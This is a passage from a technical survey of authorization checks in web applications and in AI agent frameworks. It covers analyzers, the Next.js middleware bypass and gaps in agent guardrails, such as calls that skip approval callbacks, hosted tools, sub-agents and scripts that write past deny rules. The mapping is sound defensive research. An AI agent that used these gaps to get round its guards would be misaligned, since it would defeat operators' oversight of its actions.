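- Users may read and change objects that they own.
- Anyone may read public objects.
- Everything else requires a login.
- A stored permission object may grant access to another object.
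- Users may change their own profiles but not other people's.
- Administrators may do anything.
- An application may store roles in its database and grant access through them.

Their tool, Space, analyzes applications written in Ruby on Rails, a web framework, and reports any access that none of the patterns allows. The user has to map the application's data types to those in the catalogue, for example by specifying that `Post` is an owned object and its `user` field names the owner. This took Near and Jackson 15 to 25 minutes per application.

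Space runs each handler with symbols in place of real requests and database records, following both sides of every branch. For each object that a handler displays or changes, it records the operation and the condition φ under which the code allows it. A solver then looks for a counterexample to

> C ∧ φ ⇒ the current user may perform the operation on the object,

where C stands for the rules in the catalogue. A counterexample is a situation in which the code allows an access but the catalogue doesn't.

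One application they tested was MediumClone, a small blogging platform. The relevant code, slightly simplified, was:

```ruby
class UserController < ApplicationController
  before_filter :correct_user, only: [:show, :edit]

  def update
    @user = User.find(params[:id])
    @user.update_attributes(user_params)
  end
end
```

The first line inside the class makes Rails check the user's identity before running `show` or `edit`. The developer left out `update`, which saves changes made in the profile form that `edit` displays. For `update`, φ is therefore "true", so the solver returned a counterexample in which one user changes another's profile. If the filter had covered `update`, φ would have been "the profile belongs to the current user", and the solver would have found no counterexample.

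MediumClone also let anyone change any blog post, even without logging in. No handler in the application checked who owned a post, so comparing handlers could not have revealed the missing check. Space detected it because the ownership requirement came from outside the application.

Near and Jackson started with the 50 most-watched Rails applications on GitHub, of which 30 had some access control. Space found 23 previously unknown bugs in eight of these 30 and produced ten false positives. All ten involved an application that deliberately treated one field of an object differently, such as a photo manager that let other people leave feedback on a photo but not change anything else about it. Only three of the 30 applications had more than 1,500 lines of code, and Near and Jackson say that several were abandoned or toy projects.

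Near and Jackson did not measure how many bugs Space missed. They did look for one likely cause, an application whose policy is stricter than the catalogue. For example, a shop might forbid even administrators to see saved card numbers, but Space would accept that access. They found no such policy in the 30 applications, but consider the sample too small to generalize from. Space also misses data that doesn't pass through Rails' standard database library, and bugs that appear only with more than eight objects of one type. Mistakes in the mapping can also make Space miss bugs. If a user wrongly marks a private type as public, Space accepts every read of it.

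### Measuring the misses

Evaluations often do not report false negatives. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities (2026)*, a survey of 246 security analyzers, counted only 39 papers that reported recall, the share of actual flaws that a tool finds. To calculate recall, researchers need programs whose flaws they already know.

Two recent evaluations of language-model tools include such programs. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 access control flaws that maintainers of 25 open-source applications had disclosed and fixed since 2025. Its tool first has a language model read the application and write search patterns for its routes, the combinations of address and method that clients can request. The tool then assigns each route an agent, which lists the properties the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each one, and tries to describe a request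 that would violate that property.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. It still reported two of these after they were fixed, which suggests that those two detections were not based on the actual flaw. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used rule-based analyzers, found none. An agent using the same model, but told only to audit the whole application, found three. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns, and in 24 of 30 runs it stopped because it declared the audit finished. Assigning one agent to each route found 18, so most of ABSENTIA's improvement over the single agent came from covering the whole application systematically.

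Three of the 11 misses were on routes that never entered the map, and a stronger model did not recover any of these three. In the other eight, an agent read the right route but failed to report the flaw. Recognizing the flaw requires working out what the application is supposed to allow, which also seems to be the hard part of fixing it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on 46 real vulnerabilities and found that difficulty inferring the intended policy was the main cause of failed repairs.

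ABSENTIA also produces many warnings, an average of 77 per application. A second model confirmed 51% of the warnings it examined, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

The second evaluation is of FLINT, a tool presented in *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). FLINT lets a language model propose where checks are needed and where they exist, but not decide that an access is safe. The paper requires complete mediation, meaning that every stored object a request selects must have a check. That check must concern both the authenticated caller and the object, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation.

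For each handler, the model lists the accesses to stored objects and the statements that supposedly protect them. FLINT accepts the list of accesses without verifying it, because an unnecessary entry can only add a warning. A separate program must verify each claimed check before FLINT accepts it. The program traces the source of every value in the check (the caller's login, the request, a stored record or a constant), then determines whether the check applies on every path to the access.

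One flaw that FLINT found shows why it matters where the values in a check come from. A business intelligence platform used a permission library to check whether the caller could delete an access token. The code filled in the token's details with the caller's own user ID, so the check always passed, and then deleted whichever token the request named. The model cited this as a valid check, but the verifier rejected it because none of the values came from the stored token.

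Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 57 popular applications and found 112 new vulnerabilities in 44 of them, confirming each vulnerability with a working exploit. In 40 cases the application made no authorization check, and in 41 it checked the wrong object. Unauthorized reads, which RoleCast excludes, were possible through 82 of the vulnerabilities.

To measure misses, they used 69 handlers in two versions, before and after a public fix. The figures are averages over 35 code repositories:

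| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 17% | 16% | 1% |
| Language model shown the same code as FLINT | 47% | 11% | 37% |
| FLINT | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% | 80% |
| Codex CLI | 97% | 23% | 74% |

Yang and colleagues ran two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same language model as FLINT. Both did better than FLINT on this test, even though FLINT's developers had been improving it on the same examples. By contrast, ABSENTIA's unguided agent found only three of 30 flaws. The models and applications differed, and Yang and colleagues told their agents which handler to examine. An agent that judges a given handler well may still overlook most of the handlers in an application.

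FLINT's advantage is a proof that, under five assumptions, it never clears an access based on the model's output alone. One assumption is that a permission function that appears to check access to an object really does so. Yang and colleagues also tested the verifier with 2,926 false claims about checks, and none cleared an access known to be unguarded. A model instructed to get every access approved initially got three of 34 known vulnerabilities cleared. The researchers added a rule for each weakness this exposed, but later attempts exposed more, including one in a version they had considered final.

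The proof also covers only accesses that the model listed. On five whole applications, FLINT cleared 335 of 786 handlers, and ten of those may contain an access that the model left out. CQUAL has the same limitation when its annotations are incomplete, but in FLINT a language model makes the omission.

### One filter in front of every handler

All these tools look for mistakes that can happen because each handler must make its own check. An alternative is a filter that runs before every handler and denies any request that no rule allows. If every request passes through it, the filter dominates all the handlers, including any added later.

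The difference can be as small as one word. MediumClone's filter used `only`, which lists the handlers to protect, so a forgotten handler is open. Rails also accepts `except`, which lists the handlers to leave unprotected:

```ruby
before_action :correct_user, only: [:show, :edit]   # others are open
before_action :correct_user, except: [:index]       # others are protected
```

(Rails has since renamed `before_filter` to `before_action`.) With the second form, forgetting a handler produces an error that a legitimate user will notice. In 2024, the Python framework Django added a similar option for whole applications, `LoginRequiredMiddleware`. It requires a login for every page unless the developer exempts it, so a reviewer can look for unintended public pages by reading the exemptions.

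Ten of the 23 bugs that Space found came from missing authentication, and a login filter would probably have prevented them. It wouldn't help with most of the bugs that FLINT found, because the attacker is usually a logged-in user asking for someone else's data. The filter receives an address such as `/invoices/17` and the user's identity, but the owner of invoice 17 is recorded in the database.

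*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a central filter that runs as a separate program between the clients and the application, with read access to the application's database. It identifies the user from the login token or session, finds the owner through the links between database tables, and blocks requests that the owner's rights don't cover. A language model handles cases that these facts can't settle. In tests on six applications, the filter blocked all the attacks and less than 0.7% of legitimate requests. However, the 150 attacks on the main test application were five scenarios, each repeated 30 times, so they are weaker evidence than 150 separate attacks would be.

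A filter outside the application has to interpret each request the same way the application does. If a URL contains an encoded character or the same parameter twice, the filter might check one object while the application uses another. BACGUARD therefore converts URLs to a standard form and rejects duplicate parameters that affect authorization. Its copy of the database can also be slightly out of date, so for a short time after an object changes owner, BACGUARD may check requests against the previous owner.

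### How Next.js came to skip its filter

If a request can bypass a central filter, every handler that relies on that filter is exposed. This happened in Next.js, a popular JavaScript framework whose developers disclosed the vulnerability, CVE-2025-29927, in March 2025.

Next.js lets developers write middleware, a function that runs before the framework passes a request to a page or handler. Many applications used it to check whether a visitor had logged in. Middleware can send requests to the same application, which would run the middleware again and could create an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js added an internal header to such requests, recording that the middleware had already run. If a request had this header, the server could skip the middleware and continue to the page.

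The server didn't verify where the header came from, so a client could include it in an ordinary request and Next.js would treat that request as having already passed through the middleware. The server wrongly accepted the requester's own statement that a check had taken place. The 1975 account of complete mediation guards against this by requiring a reliable way to identify the source of each request.

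The corrected server generates a random identifier and attaches it to its own internal requests. If an incoming request has the internal header without the right identifier, the server removes the header and the middleware runs as usual. The developers released the fix for Next.js versions 12 to 15. Operators who couldn't upgrade could stop outside requests with the header from reaching the application.

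Reading an affected application's own code would not have revealed the problem, because its middleware could contain a correct check and apply to every page. The path around the middleware was inside the framework, so an analysis that assumed middleware always runs first would have left that path out of its graph. FLINT similarly assumes that the guards a developer registers for a handler run before it. The flaw affected applications that ran on the Next.js server, but not those hosted by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, because its platform ran the middleware separately.

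Applications that also checked permissions in their handlers, or where they read the data, still had those checks when the middleware didn't run. A central filter and checks in the handlers therefore work well together. The filter covers a handler whose author forgot the check, and the handler can verify ownership and limit the damage if the filter fails.

The small agent runtime has a similar weakness in `resume`. Even if the runtime saved only approved calls, the saved file could still contain unapproved ones if anything else could write to it.

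### Failing when no authorization ran

Some frameworks can detect that a handler finished without any authorization check. Pundit, a library for Rails, provides one function, `authorize`, for all checks on individual objects. Calling it sets a marker for the current request, and `verify_authorized` raises an error if the marker is absent:

```ruby
class ApplicationController < ActionController::Base
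  include Pundit::Authorization
  after_action :verify_authorized
end

class PostsController < ApplicationController
  def update
    post = Post.find(params[:id])
    authorize post                  # checks, and sets the marker
    post.update!(post_params)
  end
end
```

If a developer forgets `authorize post`, any test that expects a post update to succeed will fail. CanCanCan, another Rails library, offers an equivalent called `check_authorization`. Because every check goes through one function, these features don't need to infer which branches are security checks, as RoleCast did. LSM's hooks similarly give the kernel's checks a recognizable form.

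The test is an `after_action`, so it runs after the handler, which may already have saved the change. An error in the response doesn't undo it. Pundit's documentation therefore presents the test as a development aid, not a safeguard. The test is still useful in production because the first legitimate user of an unprotected handler gets an error. Without it, honest users would see no sign that a check was missing.

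In ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, a developer can attach an authorization requirement to a handler, and separate middleware enforces it. When the middleware runs, it leaves a marker in the server's record of the request. Before running a handler that has a requirement, the framework checks for the marker and raises an error if it is missing. This catches applications in which someone forgot to install the middleware or put it in the wrong place. The marker serves the same purpose as the internal header in Next.js, but a client can't set it because it is in the server's memory.

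The features cover different omissions:

| Feature | When it acts | What it catches | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django's login middleware | Before the handler | Requests without a login, except to exempted pages | A logged-in user opening someone else's record |
| Pundit's and CanCanCan's tests | After the handler | A handler that made no authorization check | A check on the wrong object, or one made after the change |
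| ASP.NET Core's test | Before the handler | A declared requirement that no middleware enforced | A handler with no declared requirement |

None of these features compares the object checked with the object used. A handler that calls `authorize` on the current user's profile and then changes another person's profile sets Pundit's marker and passes the test. To catch this, the marker would have to identify the approved object and operation, and the code that performs the operation would first have to compare them with its own arguments.

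## Guards in current agent frameworks and audits of their source code

Developers of AI agents usually build on a framework, a library that supplies the parser, the dispatcher and the loop between the model and the tools. The main frameworks also supply guards, but their documentation lists actions that the guards never check.

### Guardrails on agents and on tools

The OpenAI Agents SDK uses the term "guardrails" for its automatic guards. An input guardrail checks the user's request, an output guardrail checks the final answer, and a tool guardrail checks a tool call before or after the tool runs.

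According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain. Suppose a reception agent hands customers over to a refund agent, and a developer attaches an input guardrail to the refund agent because it can send money. The guardrail runs in a test that starts with the refund agent, but not when a customer arrives through the reception agent.

Input guardrails can also run too late. By default they run at the same time as the agent, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a guardrail stops it. In that case, the guardrail is on the execution path but does not come before the tool call. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrail by setting `runInParallel` to `false`.

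Tool guardrails come closer to complete mediation because they run on every call to the tool they belong to, but they apply only to function tools, which the developer writes and registers. They don't cover hosted tools, which run on the provider's servers, or the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files, because both groups use different code. The built-in tools can do more damage than most function tools.

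A later edition of the guide lists two more gaps. The SDK presents hand-offs to the model as tools but executes them through separate code, so no tool guardrail checks the hand-off itself. The SDK also has no direct option for setting tool guardrails on an agent used as a tool (OpenAI).

Guards from other companies can inherit these gaps. Arcjet sells a guard for this SDK and says the guard can't deny actions in hosted tools, MCP servers, hand-offs, agents used as tools, or the computer and shell tools. The SDK sends an event when a tool starts, but code that receives the event can only observe the call.

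Human approval applies more widely, including after a hand-off and inside nested agents. When the model calls a tool marked as needing approval, the SDK pauses and returns the pending call with a saved state. The application approves or rejects the call, then resumes from that state. OpenAI recommends approval for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. An application may store the state and resume much later, so the stored copy needs the same protection as the saved session in the small runtime.

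### Review by tool name

LangChain, another framework, offers human review as middleware, which is code that runs at set points in the agent's loop. The developer lists tool names, and the agent pauses for review when the model calls one of them (LangChain). A tool missing from the list runs without review, just as a handler missing from the `only` list of a Rails filter runs without that filter.

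In the default mode, the middleware inspects the model's response before any tool runs and collects the calls that need review into one request. According to LangChain's reference page, approved tools run immediately, without interruption. A newer per-call mode pauses each listed call as it starts. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

Per-call review brings the check closer to the operation, but its position relative to other middleware then matters. Middleware listed before the review runs before the reviewer answers, and again when the agent resumes. LangChain therefore tells developers that such middleware must not have side effects before it passes the call on.

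A developer can also set a condition, so that only some calls to a tool need review. The middleware evaluates the condition again after the reviewer answers. Suppose a company requires review only outside office hours:

1. At 8 p.m. the model asks to write a file, and the agent pauses.
2. At 9 a.m. the reviewer rejects the write.
3. The agent resumes and evaluates the condition again. It is now within office hours, so the call no longer needs review.
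4. The tool writes the file.

LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call. Otherwise, the middleware can process a call without enforcing the policy. In the default mode, the middleware raises an error if the result changes for only some of the calls under review.

LangChain's guide to the middleware does not cover tools that a model provider hosts, or sub-agents. A hosted tool typically runs while the provider is still producing the response, so a check that starts after the response would be too late to stop it.

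### Calls approved before the callback runs

Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes six steps for deciding a tool call:

1. Hooks, which are functions the developer registers, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block calls that match them.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to `canUseTool`, a function the developer writes to approve or refuse calls.
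4. The permission mode may approve the call. For example, `acceptEdits` approves changes to files in the working directory, and `bypassPermissions` approves almost everything.
5. Allow rules approve calls that match them. Some calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, need no rule.
6. Any call that is still undecided goes to `canUseTool`.

A call approved in step 4 or 5 never reaches `canUseTool`, though a developer could easily assume from the name that it receives every call. Anthropic warns that checks placed in it are "silently bypassed" in these cases. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning when the application selects `bypassPermissions` or when its allow list contains a bare tool name such as `Read`, but not for `acceptEdits` or for allow rules that come from a settings file.

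A check on every tool call belongs in a `PreToolUse` hook, which runs in the first step. If the hook denies a call, the denial holds even under `bypassPermissions`. The deny and ask rules still apply to calls the hook allows, so a permissive hook can't override them.

Sub-agents inherit the more permissive modes. If the main session uses `bypassPermissions`, so do its sub-agents, even though their instructions may be less restrictive than the main agent's. Sub-agents also inherit plan mode, in which the user reviews file edits, so the main agent can't avoid the review by delegating the work.

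Some mistakes in the rules are more dangerous than others. The SDK ignores an allow rule that consists only of `*`, which is safe because the calls still need approval. It also ignores a path rule that begins with `Write`, because rules about changing files must begin with `Edit`. If the developer meant that rule to deny access to a directory, the directory stays unprotected and no error occurs.

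According to the documentation, rules about tools also cannot stop a script run by the agent from opening and writing to files itself. A deny rule for `/secrets` blocks writes there by the file-editing tools and recognizable shell commands, but not by such a script. Anthropic refers developers who need to prevent this to a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

The following table compares the guards. The last column gives the newest release that each vendor's documentation mentions.

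| Guard | When it runs | What it does not cover, according to the documentation | Newest release mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI input guardrail | With the first agent, in parallel by default | Later agents; tools that run before it finishes | None |
| OpenAI tool guardrail | Before or after a function tool | Hosted tools; built-in computer, shell and editing tools; hand-off calls | None |
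| OpenAI human approval | Before a tool marked for approval | Tools without the mark | None |
| LangChain human review | After the model's response, or as each call starts | Tools not on the list; calls that a condition exempts | LangChain 1.4.6 |
| Claude `canUseTool` | Last of six steps, or earlier under an ask rule | Calls that a mode or an allow rule has approved | Claude Code 2.1.302 |
| Claude deny rule for a path | Second of six steps | Scripts that open files themselves | Claude Code 2.1.302 |
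| Claude `PreToolUse` hook | First of six steps | No exempt tool calls listed | Claude Code 2.1.302 |

All these entries are vendors' descriptions of their own products. They reveal gaps the vendors know about but don't prove that the code has no others.

### Adding a guard from outside

A company with agents in several frameworks may prefer one guard for all of them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a guard that works with 14 frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go. In Python, the developer adds two lines to the program, and AEGIS then replaces functions in the libraries that the agent uses to contact its model.

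When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway. The gateway extracts all text up to 32 levels deep in the arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks. It also applies the developer's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS with 48 attacks, including 11 attempts at database injection, eight at shell injection and seven at escaping a permitted directory. AEGIS blocked all 48. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls, all database queries containing "OR". It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

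The paper's subtitle is "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", but the 48 attacks don't test that. They differ in what the arguments contain, not in how the call reaches the tool. Let R be the set of routes to a controlled operation, and let g(r) be 1 if the runtime calls the guard on route r and 0 if it doesn't. Path coverage is

> Σ g(r) / |R|, summed over all routes r in R.

An attack test, by contrast, succeeds when g(r) = 1 for the route it uses and the guard recognizes the attack. Forty-eight successes on one route establish that g is 1 for that route and that the guard recognizes those 48 attacks. They don't show whether g is 1 for any other route, and neither would another thousand attacks on the same route.

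The result is limited evidence even of how well the guard recognizes attacks. Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks, and six of the suite's seven categories are also categories in the guard's own list of patterns. Blocking all 48 would put the failure rate below about 6% with 95% confidence only if the attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might send.

In the small runtime, AEGIS could block all 48 attacks in `run_turn` and still leave other routes unguarded. It would inspect ordinary calls and calls by sub-agents, since both arrive in a model's response. It would inspect a call to `save_page`, but not the calls to `fetch` and `write_file` inside it. It would receive nothing when `resume` runs a stored call or `attach` reads a resource.

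Yuan and colleagues exclude such cases from their threat model, which does not cover tool calls made outside the modified libraries. An agent that contacts its model through another library would also bypass the guard entirely.

### An audit of 446 flaws in OpenClaw

The gaps above are deliberate or at least documented. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automated tools detect accidental gaps in the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. OpenClaw can use the shell, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts with the user's full privileges.

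OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026. Researchers recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. Paths that led outside their permitted directory accounted for 31, and command injection for 30.

Some of the flaws involved no tool call, so a guard in front of the dispatcher would not have inspected the data involved. In GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4, the runtime put the name of the user's working directory into the model's instructions without cleaning it. A directory name can contain characters that break the structure of the instructions, and the remedy for this class of flaw is to remove those characters before inserting the name. In GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv, the runtime copied a web address used with the messaging service Telegram into an error message. Such addresses can contain credentials,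 which the runtime should remove before displaying or logging the address.

ClawAudit, a tool by Zhang, Li and colleagues, adds rules for agent runtimes to two existing analyzers. Semgrep looks for patterns in a program's syntax, and CodeQL runs queries on a database built from the code. The researchers studied the 229 advisories published before April 1 and wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. They then tested the rules once on the 217 later advisories.

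On these later advisories, the new rules raised Semgrep's recall from 22% to 67% and CodeQL's from 14% to 75%. The recall on the earlier advisories was similar, so the rules had not simply memorized the code that inspired them. For individual classes of flaw, the researchers combined both periods:

| Class of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep alone | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL alone | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
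|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following symbolic links | 15 | 0% | 87% | 20% | 87% |
| Check-to-use gap | 10 | 10% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Path outside permitted directory | 31 | 16% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Missing authentication | 10 | 50% | 80% | 30% | 100% |
| Authorization bypass (CWE-863) | 77 | 23% | 58% | 9% | 81% |
| Missing authorization (CWE-285) | 18 | 17% | 67% | 0% | 83% |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
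| Resource chosen by the user (CWE-639) | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | 13% | 38% | 13% | 50% |

CWE is a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Zhang, Li and colleagues label both CWE-285 and CWE-862 "missing authorization", but in the catalogue CWE-285 is the broader category of improper authorization. CWE-862 covers programs that perform no authorization check, so it is the closest match to a failure of complete mediation. CodeQL with ClawAudit detected four of those ten flaws. The sample is small, but it suggests that the overall figure of 75% may not apply to missing checks.

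Even the higher figures are generous, because the researchers counted a flaw as detected if the tool reported anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it. An unrelated warning could therefore count as a success. They scanned only those files and did not scan the fixed versions to see whether the warnings disappeared. That check matters because, in FLINT's evaluation on web applications, Semgrep flagged fixed handlers almost as often as vulnerable ones.

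To estimate false positives, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the tools on a complete June 2026 version of OpenClaw, which has about 16,400 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Semgrep with the new rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL produced 3,756. A reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool and judged three of each 25 correct, a precision of 12%. The researchers spread the sample across the rules, and none of the sampled findings from the rules with the most findings were correct, so precision across the full output may be even lower.

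### Why rules miss an unstated intention

Most of the high-volume rules in ClawAudit ask whether a function contains a certain operation but not the matching guard. This works well if the operation always needs the same guard. The two functions below illustrate the difference:

```js
function readNote(requested) {
  return fs.readFileSync(path.join(NOTES, requested));
}

function cancelTask(id) {
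  tasks.get(id).cancel();
}
```

`readNote` joins a directory to a name supplied from outside. Unless the program verifies that the result is still inside the directory, a name containing `..` could lead to any file. An analyst can see that a check belongs here without knowing anything about the application. A rule can look for uses of `path.join` that lack a call to one of the usual checking functions.

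`cancelTask` is correct if all users share one list of tasks, but it lacks an ownership check if each task belongs to one user. The code is identical in both cases, so whether it has a bug depends on what the developers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues also conclude that someone has to supply the intended policy for authorization, ownership and incomplete lists. A rule can still help when the application has a named function for the check and most handlers call it.

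Finding the name of a guard is also weaker than showing that the guard dominates the operation. One of ClawAudit's published CodeQL queries looks for `path.join` with a suspicious argument and stays silent if the same function contains any call named `startsWith`, among other names. That call might be on another branch, come after the file access or examine a different string:

```js
function readNote(requested) {
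  if (requested.startsWith("draft-")) showDraftLabel();
  return fs.readFileSync(path.join(NOTES, requested));
}
```

This version is no safer than the original, but the query would no longer report it. The opposite error occurs when the guard is in a helper function that the rule doesn't recognize. The researchers found that this was a common cause of false positives, and that CodeQL sometimes missed a guard because the code called it under another name.

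Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a stronger analysis for future work, which would infer policies from existing permission functions and past fixes. It would then require every path to an operation on a resource to pass first through a check that ties the resource to the current user. This would correct the weakness in the example above. But like the kernel tools, the analysis would rely on existing checks, so it could also miss an operation that no code protects.

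### Searching workflow graphs

Some frameworks have developers describe an agent as a graph, which makes part of this analysis easier. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool or a human review, and the edges show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from LangGraph (LangChain's library for building workflows), CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK.

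Agentproof makes six structural checks. Four cover the program's flow: whether the exit is reachable, whether every reachable step can lead to an exit, whether any step is a dead end, and whether the edges leaving a branching step have conditions. The fifth requires each tool step to declare its tools. The sixth requires human review and is the only one relevant to mediation.

In its basic form, this check is satisfied by a human node anywhere in the graph. A workflow that deletes an account and then asks a person to review the summary email would pass. An optional version takes a set S of sensitive tools and tests the actual property:

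> Every path from the entry node to a tool in S passes through a human node.

Agentproof uses the deletion test for complete mediation described earlier, with human reviewers as the guards, and reports any path that remains. The test considers every path in the graph, including ones the model might never choose, so it has no false negatives if the graph is correct.

The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, partly to include typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, and ten failed the basic test for a human node. They give no separate results for the optional version, which is supported only by a proof. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

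Agentproof also lets developers write rules about the order of events, but these are a poor fit for mediation. One of the published examples is:

```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

`F` means "at some later point", so the rule requires approval after deployment. Under Xavier and colleagues' definition of this form, a violation occurs only if a second deployment happens before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never requests approval doesn't violate the rule. The rule language has no direct way to require that approval come first, so a developer who wants a guard before an action should use the optional graph check.

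The proof also depends on a correct graph. Agentproof treats a LangGraph step as human if its name contains "human". A review step called `manager_approval` would therefore count as a model call, causing a false positive. A step called `humanize_reply` would count as a human reviewer, which could hide the lack of a real one. Apart from such misclassifications, the extractors made no errors in the nodes and edges of 27 test cases, but those cases used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks.

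The graph also does not show what a tool's code does. If `save_page` were a node, Agentproof would not detect that its code also writes files. Some frameworks let a program change the graph while it runs, and the result then holds only if Agentproof checks the new graph.

### Scanning Python tools and MCP settings

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) checks the code inside tools that Agentproof treats as single steps. Its 57 rules cover Python code, passwords left in files, and the settings that connect an agent to MCP servers. On 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, it found 40 and produced six false positives, while Semgrep found ten.

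For Python code, Agent Audit traces data from a function's inputs to dangerous operations, such as running a command. It treats a finding as more serious if the function is a tool, because a model can then choose the inputs. To recognize tools, it looks for 12 patterns used by LangChain, CrewAI and similar frameworks. Findings start with a confidence of 0.90 in a tool and 0.55 in an ordinary function. A confidence of at least 0.60 produces a warning, while one between 0.30 and 0.60 is only informational. If a developer registers tools in a way that doesn't match these patterns, the same flaw may be reported as informational instead of as a warning.

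Agent Audit also multiplies the confidence score by 0.20 when the function appears to clean its input. Any one of several steps counts as cleaning, including Python's `isinstance`, which tests a value's type but does not make a string safe to run as a command. Without other adjustments, this reduces a score of 0.90 to 0.18, and Agent Audit hides findings below 0.30.

Only a few of Agent Audit's 57 rules concern mediation. Some flag MCP settings that leave servers without authentication or a sandbox, or that allow access to too much of the file system. Another flags code that starts a program without a sandbox. These rules can reveal a missing or overly permissive barrier, but none tests whether every route to a tool passes the guard. The data tracing also stops at the end of each function, so it can't follow a value from the dispatcher through a tool and into a helper function. For JavaScript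 and TypeScript, Agent Audit only matches text patterns.

### Calls that the source code doesn't show

An analysis needs a call graph to search all routes through a runtime. PeX relied on declared structure types to build one for the Linux kernel, but Python and JavaScript programs often declare no such types and can create, replace and load functions while running.

A registry such as `TOOLS` is the least difficult case. Even so, listing its entries from the source code fails if a program builds the name from text or finds a function with Python's `getattr`, which looks up an attribute by a name computed at run time.

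Decorators are harder because they can change which function a name refers to. A decorator is a function that receives another function and usually returns a replacement. In this example, `guarded` returns a version that calls the guard first, and `register` adds whatever function it receives to `TOOLS`, then returns it:

```python
@register("write_file")
@guarded
def write_file(session, path, text): ...

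@guarded
@register("delete_file")
def delete_file(session, path): ...
```

Python applies the decorator nearest the function first, so `TOOLS` contains the guarded version of `write_file` but the original version of `delete_file`. When the model generates a `delete_file` call, the dispatcher takes the function from `TOOLS` and runs it without a check. Other code that calls `delete_file` by name gets the guarded version, so a test that calls the function directly would pass. A rule that only looks for `@guarded` would accept both tools. An analysis has to model what each decorator returns and stores to find the error.

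Callbacks separate the place where a program supplies a function from the place that calls it. A messaging feature might register a function to handle the event `"message"`, and library code calls that function when a message arrives. The analysis has to match the registration to the call by the event's name. Otherwise the function appears to have no caller, and an analyst who doesn't treat it as an entry point will miss every route that begins there.

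Plug-ins may not exist yet when the analysis runs. OpenClaw loads skills, which are packages of instructions and code from other developers, and JavaScript's `require` and Python's `importlib` can both load a module whose name the program works out at run time. PeX could choose the targets of the kernel's indirect calls from functions in the source code, but the target of a call to a plug-in may not be in the source code being analyzed.

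A program can also replace existing functions, which is how AEGIS installs its guard when the program starts. An analysis of the original source would therefore find no guard. Source analysis can also find a guard that no longer works when the program runs, as in the earlier example where a single assignment disables it.

Following data through a large runtime can also take too long. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran CodeQL's 104 standard security queries on OpenClaw, 21 of them, including those for command injection and forged network requests, did not finish within four hours. They attribute this to the runtime's many long data routes. Their own queries finished in seconds or minutes, but mostly looked for guards within one function.

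For a small runtime, a developer can find some of the hidden calls by starting the program and printing the functions in `TOOLS`. This would expose the unguarded `delete_file`. The list is accurate only until the next registration, so the developer has to repeat the test whenever a plug-in loads or an MCP server changes its tools.

Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that an agent's program is spread across prompts, tools, memory and plans, and that the agent may revise its instructions or generate new code during a run. An analysis completed before the run can't list the calls in code that doesn't exist yet. To control that code, the runtime has to guard the operations the code can reach, such as the system calls that open files and network connections.

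## Measuring which agent actions a guard sees

Source code doesn't list every call an agent can make, so a developer may also want to run the agent and compare the guard's log with what happened on the computer. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) did this for eight placements of a control, meaning any component that checks or blocks an agent's actions. They replayed the same 15 actions with each placement and used a separate log of kernel events to determine which took effect. No placement checked more than seven of them.

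In the earlier Linux study, one instrumented kernel recorded both the checks and the operations. guardscope keeps the two records separate, so the evidence about a guard doesn't come only from that guard.

### Fifteen paths from a decision to an effect

guardscope starts from a list of 15 action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can reach its effect. They fall into nine families:

| Family | Paths |
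|---|---|
| Inside the runtime's process | A tool that only changes data in memory; a tool that opens files or sockets itself |
| Spawned processes | A subprocess that ends before the tool returns; a background process that keeps running |
| Network access | A direct connection to another computer; a connection through a local helper program |
| Remote tool server | A tool call over HTTP |
| Local tool server | A tool call over standard input and output (stdio); a tool call over another local channel |
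| Nested call | A tool whose own code calls a tool server |
| Delegation | Work handed to a sub-agent |
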